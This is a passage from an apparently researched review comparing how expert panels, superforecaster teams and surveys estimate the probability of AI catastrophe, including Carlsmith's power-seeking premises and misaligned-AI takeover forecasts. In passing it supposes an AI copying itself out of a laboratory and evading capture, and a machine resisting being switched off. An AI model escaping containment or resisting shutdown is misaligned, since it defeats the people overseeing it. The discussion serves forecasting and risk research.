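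To address the problem, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is a weak test, because he already knew his first answer and tried to make the versions consistent. He also had a good reply to the objection, that a short argument can hide necessary steps. Someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe in one go may forget that several things have to go wrong.

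The commenter on SaferAI's account thought that asking cybersecurity experts directly about annual damage would give better estimates than combining their answers to narrow questions. SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier and agreed more on them. The commenter considered this a bad reason. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model, and an analyst who publishes only the model's total hides that disagreement.

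The commenter is right about the agreement, but SaferAI had two better arguments for breaking a question down. Studies from 1988 to 1996 found that doing so led to better estimates, though SaferAI admitted that these findings might not apply to its own models. A direct question also doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which a defender needs to know.

Organisers could largely settle the matter by randomly assigning some experts to estimate the steps and others to estimate the total. For cybercrime, they could compare both results with actual losses a year later. Until somebody does this, it seems prudent to ask every expert for both and publish any gap. In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, experts judged the severity of outcomes directly, which avoided the problem of long chains but gave no breakdown of the steps.

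### False precision

Critics also object that a calculation makes guesses look like measurements. Participants at Jackson's workshop doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the evidence was so limited, since each additional part needs another poorly supported number. Carlsmith warned readers to hold his figures "very lightly", but 5% is easier to quote than a range from 1% to 40%.

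Andrew Lohn, who had helped to run RAND's nuclear workshops, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability mixes up chance and ignorance. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have firm evidence for only one star among the six sides, which gives a "belief" of 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, which gives a "plausibility" of 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

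An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might have no doubts about the evidence and think that a quarter of it points toward catastrophe and the rest against. Another expert might give the same answer while knowing almost nothing. Lohn proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side. This would take little extra effort, but governments that divide a budget between risks would still need probabilities. Lohn accepts that probabilities often suit cyberattacks, which are common enough to provide statistics.

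The usual defence of rough numbers is that they expose assumptions to criticism. SaferAI points to WASH-1400, a study of nuclear reactor safety. Critics attacked the study, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such an event. Diagrams and rankings can therefore be useful even if the total risk estimate is wrong. The comparison is limited because AI systems, unlike reactors, do not have parts with known failure rates.

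Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage but rank the same safeguard as more effective, and that ranking may be all a decision-maker needs. Their agreement is weaker evidence, however, if they rely on the same experts or have the same blind spots.

### Thresholds, company frameworks and regulation

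Nuclear regulators eventually set numerical limits, such as a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. AI companies have mostly set limits on capabilities and described them in words. SaferAI cites an OpenAI threshold that depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats. SaferAI objects that people can interpret such wording differently and that a company can easily revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

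Legislators have created a demand for better methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In earlier work, Jackson and several colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to turn verbal thresholds into probabilities that would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

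SaferAI has begun working with government AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations build their own models. It does not name any company or regulator that has used its figures to set a threshold, and its warning about unvalidated estimates is a good reason not to do so yet.

The existing models also don't measure exactly what the laws cover. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess risks that could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The death toll of the epidemic in the biological study is 2,000 times the law's threshold. SaferAI's models add up a year's damage from many separate attacks, so a scenario could exceed $1 billion without including any event that meets the law's thresholds.

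## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by deliberating forecasting teams

Deliberating forecasting teams consist mainly of people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about other subjects, whereas risk modellers have mostly asked people who know AI or a field it might disrupt. In 2022 and 2023, two such teams estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, and both had studied Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Samotsvety, an independent group, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Superforecasters working for the company Good Judgment gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

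### Who gets onto a team

Good Judgment grew out of a research project that won a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams. According to Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. If their accuracy had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Good Judgment insists in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that superforecasting is a team-based process and not a synonym for being good at forecasting.

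Samotsvety began with three people, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, who competed as a team on a platform now called INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first places in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 the team's relative score was −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the next team (lower is better). The three later invited other forecasters with strong records. On the public site Good Judgment Open, the members' Brier scores are between 18% and 37% lower than the median. A Brier score averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score means more accurate forecasts.

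Several members of Samotsvety are also superforecasters, so the two teams draw on overlapping pools of people. But some joined Samotsvety through social connections. Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk.

### Samotsvety's forecasts of 2022

The FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder, asked Samotsvety three questions about AGI, and a reader of Lifland's blog asked for two more forecasts. The group had already spent several weekly meetings going through Carlsmith's report, though some members had only skimmed it. Lifland sent out a survey and got 11 answers. For each question he dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. Samotsvety (2022) published these results:

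| Question | All 11 | Five who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
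| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

AGI here meant AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would.

The forecasters behind the 25% figure still disagreed widely after weeks of shared discussion. The most worried member's odds of a takeover were almost 350 times the least worried member's. Lifland published no reasons for the forecasts because the forecasters did not have time to write them up, so readers can't tell what the most and least worried members disagreed about.

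The five members from outside effective altruism thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole group did, but thought disaster much less likely. Their doubts were apparently about the danger of advanced AI rather than whether anyone would build it, though five people are too few to support much more than that.

### Later dates and a different catastrophe

In January 2023, eight members met to update their AGI dates for a literature review that Epoch, a research organisation, was preparing. They used a new definition, under which AGI would arrive when someone developed a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. The judges would try in good faith to unmask the machine, which would pass if at least half of them rated it more human than at least a third of the human contestants.

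The eight forecasters in Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI, on average, a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The years by which they gave it a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041. Four months earlier, the group had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. An increase from about a third to about a half is large for four months, though Samotsvety described its old numbers as "a bit lower". The change in definition may explain some of the increase.

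The members explained the rise partly by their own experience with new AI systems, and partly by a change of method. They had come to rely less on rules such as Laplace's law and more on imagining progress year by year. Laplace's law estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of failed tries. After n years without AGI, the chance of getting it within the next m years is

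1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

There were 67 such years from 1956, when AI became a research field, through the end of 2022. The law then gives 23% for the next twenty years, less than half the group's new estimate. This calculation uses no information about AI except the field's age.

Samotsvety's mean date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026. If AGI on this definition has not arrived by then, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, because the group gave that outcome a 90% chance. The five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 was far easier than Samotsvety's, so it does not settle the forecast.

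In October 2024, Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. The six individual forecasts were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% (Samotsvety, 2024). Their geometric mean of odds is 9.7%, their median 13% and their arithmetic mean 17.3%. The published figure of 10% is the lowest of these three, rounded. This ranks AI below war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%) but well above biological weapons (2.2%).

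The comments show how individual members reached such different numbers. One gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and a million deaths a 70% chance if it did and a 20% chance if it didn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

One forecaster included wars fought with AI, though someone asked in another comment whether such wars counted. A second forecaster started from forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A third reported moving "between 0.2% and 20%".

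A commenter on *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, a forum version of the same post, called the exercise "pretty casual" and said one could imagine ten or a hundred times more effort going into it. The post shows small signs of this, such as giving a third world war a 12% probability in its summary table but 15% in the detailed entry.

The three exercises differ in outcome and period, so they don't show that Samotsvety's estimate of AI risk fell from 25% to 10%. A million deaths is a much lower threshold than a takeover, but the forecast for it covers ten years instead of 78.

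### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment's exercise was better organised. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report separately and gave a probability for each premise. The company then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another, and others added their judgments. After a last round of updating in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, compares the result with his own estimates:

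| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters working alone | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced, planning AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. It disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
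| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more convinced than Carlsmith that the technology was coming and that making it safe would be hard. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they were less convinced than he was that failures would become hugely expensive, and they doubted even more that failures would permanently disempower humanity.

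Multiplying all six final medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the group gave when asked directly. Critics of long chains predict this kind of gap. The product of medians need not equal the median of the products, so the mismatch alone does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. Individual answers are stronger evidence of inconsistency. One AI expert's six probabilities multiply to less than 0.01%, yet the same person gave 5% overall. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but that expert answered 15% when asked directly. A non-expert answered "20% or around 0%".

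The product and the direct estimate also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The medians for the last three premises all fell, enough to cut the product from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the direct estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Whether discussion seems to have made the group more or less worried therefore depends on which estimate one trusts. New people had also joined in the meantime, so neither change is clear evidence of persuasion.

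Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters let Good Judgment publish their reviews, so critics can examine individual reasoning. The reviews did not change Carlsmith's views much. He thought the sixth premise was largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record gives no special authority. He seems right, because a superforecaster who thinks AI rule might be fine for humanity is making a value judgment that cannot be scored against later events. The drop from 95% to 40% on this premise alone cuts the total probability by more than half.

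### Sentinel and the Swift Centre

Sentinel drew its foresight team from Samotsvety's top forecasters and moved them to shorter-term questions. The team watches current events for signs of a global disaster and alerts an emergency response team if the danger looks high enough. For Sentinel's newsletter, language models filter millions of news items a week, and the forecasters then discuss the remaining items and add probabilities. Events to watch can include a chatbot maker's joke about having achieved AGI as well as a North Korean missile test.

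Sentinel stresses that it works on the time-scales best suited to judgmental forecasting. This makes Samotsvety's long-range forecasts look weaker, because many of the people who made them are also involved in Sentinel.

At least two Samotsvety members, Jared Leibowich and Tolga Bilge, also forecast for the Swift Centre, another organisation that assembles experienced forecasters. Agreement between the two groups would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common. The same is true of the conference polls whose participants overlapped.

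### From a factor of 25 to a factor of four

Samotsvety's forecast of 25% and Good Judgment's forecast of 1% were answers to different questions. Samotsvety's question covered thirty more years, excluded worlds where an earlier catastrophe prevented advanced AI, and counted a takeover whether or not it was bad for humanity.

Each team also answered a question that assumed AGI would be developed by 2070, which makes their answers much easier to compare. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. These estimates differ by a factor of about six. The shared assumption removes the teams' considerable disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance within twenty years, and the superforecasters gave it 12%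 by 2043. The questions still differ in wording, because Samotsvety's also covered catastrophes that people might cause with AI.

Recruitment explains some of the remaining difference. The five Samotsvety members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism gave 23%, just under four times the superforecasters' figure. Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important may be more likely to take part. People who think AI risk is science fiction may also join a panel and spend little time on the question, which could bias its forecast downward.

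The remaining factor of four probably reflects how the forecasters weighed arguments against base rates, and which base rates they chose. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects dozens or hundreds of classes that a forecaster might use for AI risk, and the choice among them can change the estimate greatly. In one family, based on what has happened to other species, the estimates run from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.014%, so the averaging rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than 400.

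Arguments about how AI would behave can move forecasts in the other direction. Someone who accepts that a machine smarter than people would resist being switched off has no reason to look up how often species or inventions destroy their makers. A generalist may reply that clever arguments for imminent disaster have a poor record. Relying on arguments and relying on past frequencies are both defensible, and forecasters with equally good scores can do either.

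More discussion might narrow the gap, but forecasters may not discuss much even when the process calls for it. Hadshar describes a four-stage deliberative process in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But a participant commenting on Carlsmith's post wrote that "barely any arguing happened, at least in my subgroup", and thought much less effort had gone into the estimates than readers assumed.

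### Does skill over months carry over to decades?

Trusting either team's forecasts means assuming that people who are good at questions about next year are also good at questions about 2100. Samotsvety noted that its record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months.

There is a reasonable case for the assumption. Superforecasters' rankings persist, which shows that they have some general skill. That skill probably includes habits such as checking base rates and changing one's mind in small steps, and there is no obvious reason these would stop helping on questions more than a year out. Carlsmith suggested that successful forecasters may be best at deciding how much weight each consideration deserves. Long-range forecasting requires that skill too, and it would be hard to see in written reviews.

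Armstrong and Sotala's objection about feedback applies here too, because nobody has had feedback on a forecast for 2100. Short-range records are also weak evidence of accuracy on small probabilities. Suppose a team gives 1% to each of 38 independent events and none of them happens. The chance of this result is 68% if the true probability of each event is 1%, and 21% if it is 4%. The result therefore favours 1% over 4% by only about three to one, and the dispute over AI is about this sort of difference.

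The tournament has provided a small but direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their views on any long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A reader therefore cannot settle the argument about AI by siding with whoever has scored best so far. The result does not show that skill fails to transfer to long-term forecasts, since accurate forecasters might be better at those too and still disagree with one another.

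Four of the questions concerned AI performance on academic tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
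| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same advance in language models was behind all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about three to one. Being right about how fast AI improves also does not guarantee being right about whether it will kill people.

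The same caution helped the superforecasters elsewhere. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Such questions therefore teach forecasters to distrust predictions of upheaval, which works well in most years but would mislead them badly in the year of an AI catastrophe.

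### Questions that resolve by 2030

Intermediate questions could help if the two sides expect different answers. For example, the tournament includes a question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. More questions of this kind resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views on long-term risk.

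A question is informative if its answer would change the long-range forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI will copy itself out of a laboratory and evade capture for a month. If that happened, they would raise their extinction forecast to 13%, and if it did not, they would lower it to 3%, an average change of 3.2 percentage points. The answer to a question about the price of computer chips might not change their forecast at all.

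Researchers have looked for better forecasting questions by interviewing experts about what would change their minds, then asking eight skilled forecasters how each possible answer would affect their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. On average, the resulting questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is promising, but the measure reflects only those eight people's judgments. The questions also help only if forecasters update when the answers are known. For example, a sceptic who said in 2022 that an AI winning gold at a mathematics Olympiad would be alarming could dismiss the result in 2025 because it was limited to mathematics.

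Asking the same people repeatedly would reveal such shifts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, compares this to surveys in which economists have forecast inflation and growth since the 1960s. Such shifts are hard to see in Samotsvety's series because the group changed its question each time.

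### Funders, researchers and headlines

Funders commissioned much of this work. The FTX Future Fund started the superforecaster review, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed in late 2022. Open Philanthropy also employed Carlsmith, so it was paying for an outside check on its own researcher's argument. The resulting estimate was a fifth of his. That counts in Open Philanthropy's favour, although there is no sign that it reallocated money as a result.

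The project's best-documented effect was on Carlsmith himself. He did not adopt the 1% estimate, but said that this project and others had made him "somewhat more skeptical" of his own view. He reasoned that he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had given high numbers, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also used superforecasters, who made up nine of the 11 people in its group of sceptics.

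Lifland ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk. His first choice was individuals with good judgment who had studied the subject at length, followed by Samotsvety and then superforecasters. He admitted to bias about Samotsvety, his own team. He ranked AI experts with good judgment who had not spent long on the question below all three. He gave little weight to Metaculus, where he guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report.

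Newspapers have focused on the contrast between superforecasters and AI experts. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse* repeats the Economist's figures from the tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the experts gave it 3%. The Economist reported extinction separately from lesser catastrophes, a distinction readers need.

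Other coverage has been less careful. Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* says that articles by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror about the project's revised dates contained substantial errors. The Guardian's headline said that an expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", although the forecast was of when AGI will arrive.

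## How the results compare with one-shot surveys of AI researchers

Few of the panels described so far had more than 300 members. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, sends one questionnaire to thousands of AI researchers, who answer it alone and never see each other's answers. If a panel that deliberates for weeks produces much the same estimates as a 15-minute questionnaire, its organisers need another reason for the extra work.

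### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), is the largest. The researchers invited people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. AI Impacts counts 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. AI Impacts presents the newest edition, which is smaller, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the report's subtitle summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

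In 2023 Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a probability distribution, for example the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

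The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

The response rate was 15%, so worried researchers could easily be over-represented. Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people with a special interest in AI safety do not account for the figure. It is still unknown what uninterested researchers who ignored the invitation would have said.

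Selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to attend. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and its median answer was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several differences between the two surveys, including different wording and a gap of more than two years, but most of the tenfold difference between the medians is probably due to the kind of person who goes to such an event. The paper also gives the AI researchers' mean answer, 16.2%, which is more than three times their median.

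### Tasks, occupations and other changes of wording

Grace's team asked some respondents, chosen at random, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

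As in 2016, the two dates are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Random assignment rules out the explanation that optimists answered one question and pessimists the other. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to predict when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to choose a later date.

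A small change in question format had a large effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

The two dates are 69 years apart, about five times the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Differences between surveys with different wording may therefore result more from the wording than from developments in AI.

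The answers about extinction also seem inconsistent. One group's median probability was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general. Another group's was 10% for the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. But the two groups gave similar answers, with 47% of the first and 51% of the second putting the probability at about 10% or more. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

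The way the question was asked had a much larger effect in a Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction by 2100 from any cause. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, reports that the median was 5% when people answered in percentages. When the organisers gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

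AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that it knows of only one study with this result. The first point is convincing for the AI Impacts respondents, many of whom gave well over 5%. But nobody has shown which format better captures what people believe. Most structured exercises have also asked for percentages, so they have the same problem.

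### What structure adds

Organisers of structured exercises hope for full probability distributions, fewer misunderstandings, reasons that others can read, and opinions that improve after feedback.

AI Impacts collects probability distributions without a panel, by asking respondents in a single sitting when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and how it would turn out. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which asking only whether they were optimistic would not have shown.

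Repeated rounds could in theory correct misunderstandings, but the evidence that they do is weaker. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri's team expected Delphi rounds to help experts who differed only because they had misread a definition. The gap between forecast dates for automating tasks and occupations in Grace's surveys looks like an ideal test. An organiser could show people both dates, explain the contradiction and ask them to answer again, but those surveys have no second round. One-shot surveys can also catch some problems in advance, and AI Impacts had people think aloud while they tried out its questions. At SaferAI's workshop on cybercrime, the organisers found that two of seven participants had misunderstood the question and removed their answers, which an ordinary survey would probably have counted.

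Structured panels have a clearer advantage in recording reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation. These explanations can show whether a low estimate of catastrophe comes from a belief that advanced AI is far off or that it will be safe. AI Impacts also asks some respondents open questions, but its fifteen-minute survey leaves little time to answer them. Almost nobody will read all of the panel's explanations, however, so most readers depend on the organisers' summary.

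### How much people move

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to see whether argument brings people's views closer together. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally read the work of another team. They could win rewards for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

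At the end of the forecasting, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%). According to Grace and colleagues, the 95% intervals were 0.10–0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49–10% for the AI experts. The intervals overlap slightly, so some of the difference could be due to chance in who took part, but the two groups clearly still disagreed after months of forecasting.

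If the other subgroups argued as little as the one whose member complained, the tournament was a weak test of whether argument changes people's minds. In 2023 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the same institute ran a stronger test, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For weeks, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it discussed each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

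Neither group moved much towards the other. The sceptics' final median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%, more than 160 times as high. By their own estimates, learning the answer to one of the best questions they found for 2030 would narrow this gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. A lack of effort is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the two groups understood each other's arguments better by the end and still weighed them differently.

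Forecasts also shift somewhat without feedback, so a change between rounds does not prove that the panel learned something. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 resurvey of people who had taken the AI Impacts survey in 2016. Their combined 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, close to the original survey's result. The 14-year shift happened without any discussion, but in a Delphi panel the organiser would probably have credited the discussion for it. A fair test of feedback needs a comparison group that answers twice without feedback in between.

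### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) falls between a survey and a Delphi study. Since summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has sent monthly questionnaires to AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants give reasons for their answers and sometimes answer an earlier question again, but the institute does not ask them to reach a consensus.

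Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. AGI meant a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Those who thought this would happen also said when.

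The median expert gave this an 80% chance, with 2050 as the median date if it happened. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' median 50% date for AGI, 2050, assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, and their median chance that it won't is 20%. Someone who held both median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), rather than 50%. Their overall chance would reach 50% at the date that has a 62.5% chance if the panel agrees before 2100 (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The median expert put the 75% point at 2065, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057.

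That is a decade later than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, even though LEAP's milestone is easier and its panellists had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. HLMI includes physical work and must cost less than human workers. The wording may explain part of the difference, because LEAP's members were predicting when their colleagues would be convinced, and convincing them might take years. More structured elicitation has not produced distinctive dates. AI Impacts lists twelve surveys whose median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI run from 2035 to 2074, a range that includes LEAP's date and Samotsvety's.

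LEAP's main advantage over one-shot surveys is that it can follow the same people over time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. A technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7, electricity scores 8 and agriculture scores 9. The experts' average prediction rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

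In nine months, the superforecasters shifted their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did, without anyone trying to persuade them. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, against 46% among the AI experts. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did. The questions and participants differed, but new AI systems seem to have changed superforecasters' minds more than the arguments of 2022 had.

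### Forecasts against results by late 2026

Most forecasts that people can now check predicted slower AI progress than occurred. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and on three benchmarks, and the superforecasters underestimated them by more.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several later forecasts with what happened. The table adds figures that the Forecasting Research Institute published.

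| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of LEAP) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (LEAP's median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
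| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics | About 2054 (AI Impacts survey, December 2024) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that LEAP's median expert expected a programming score of 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed and before the institute published the forecast, though other sets may be harder.

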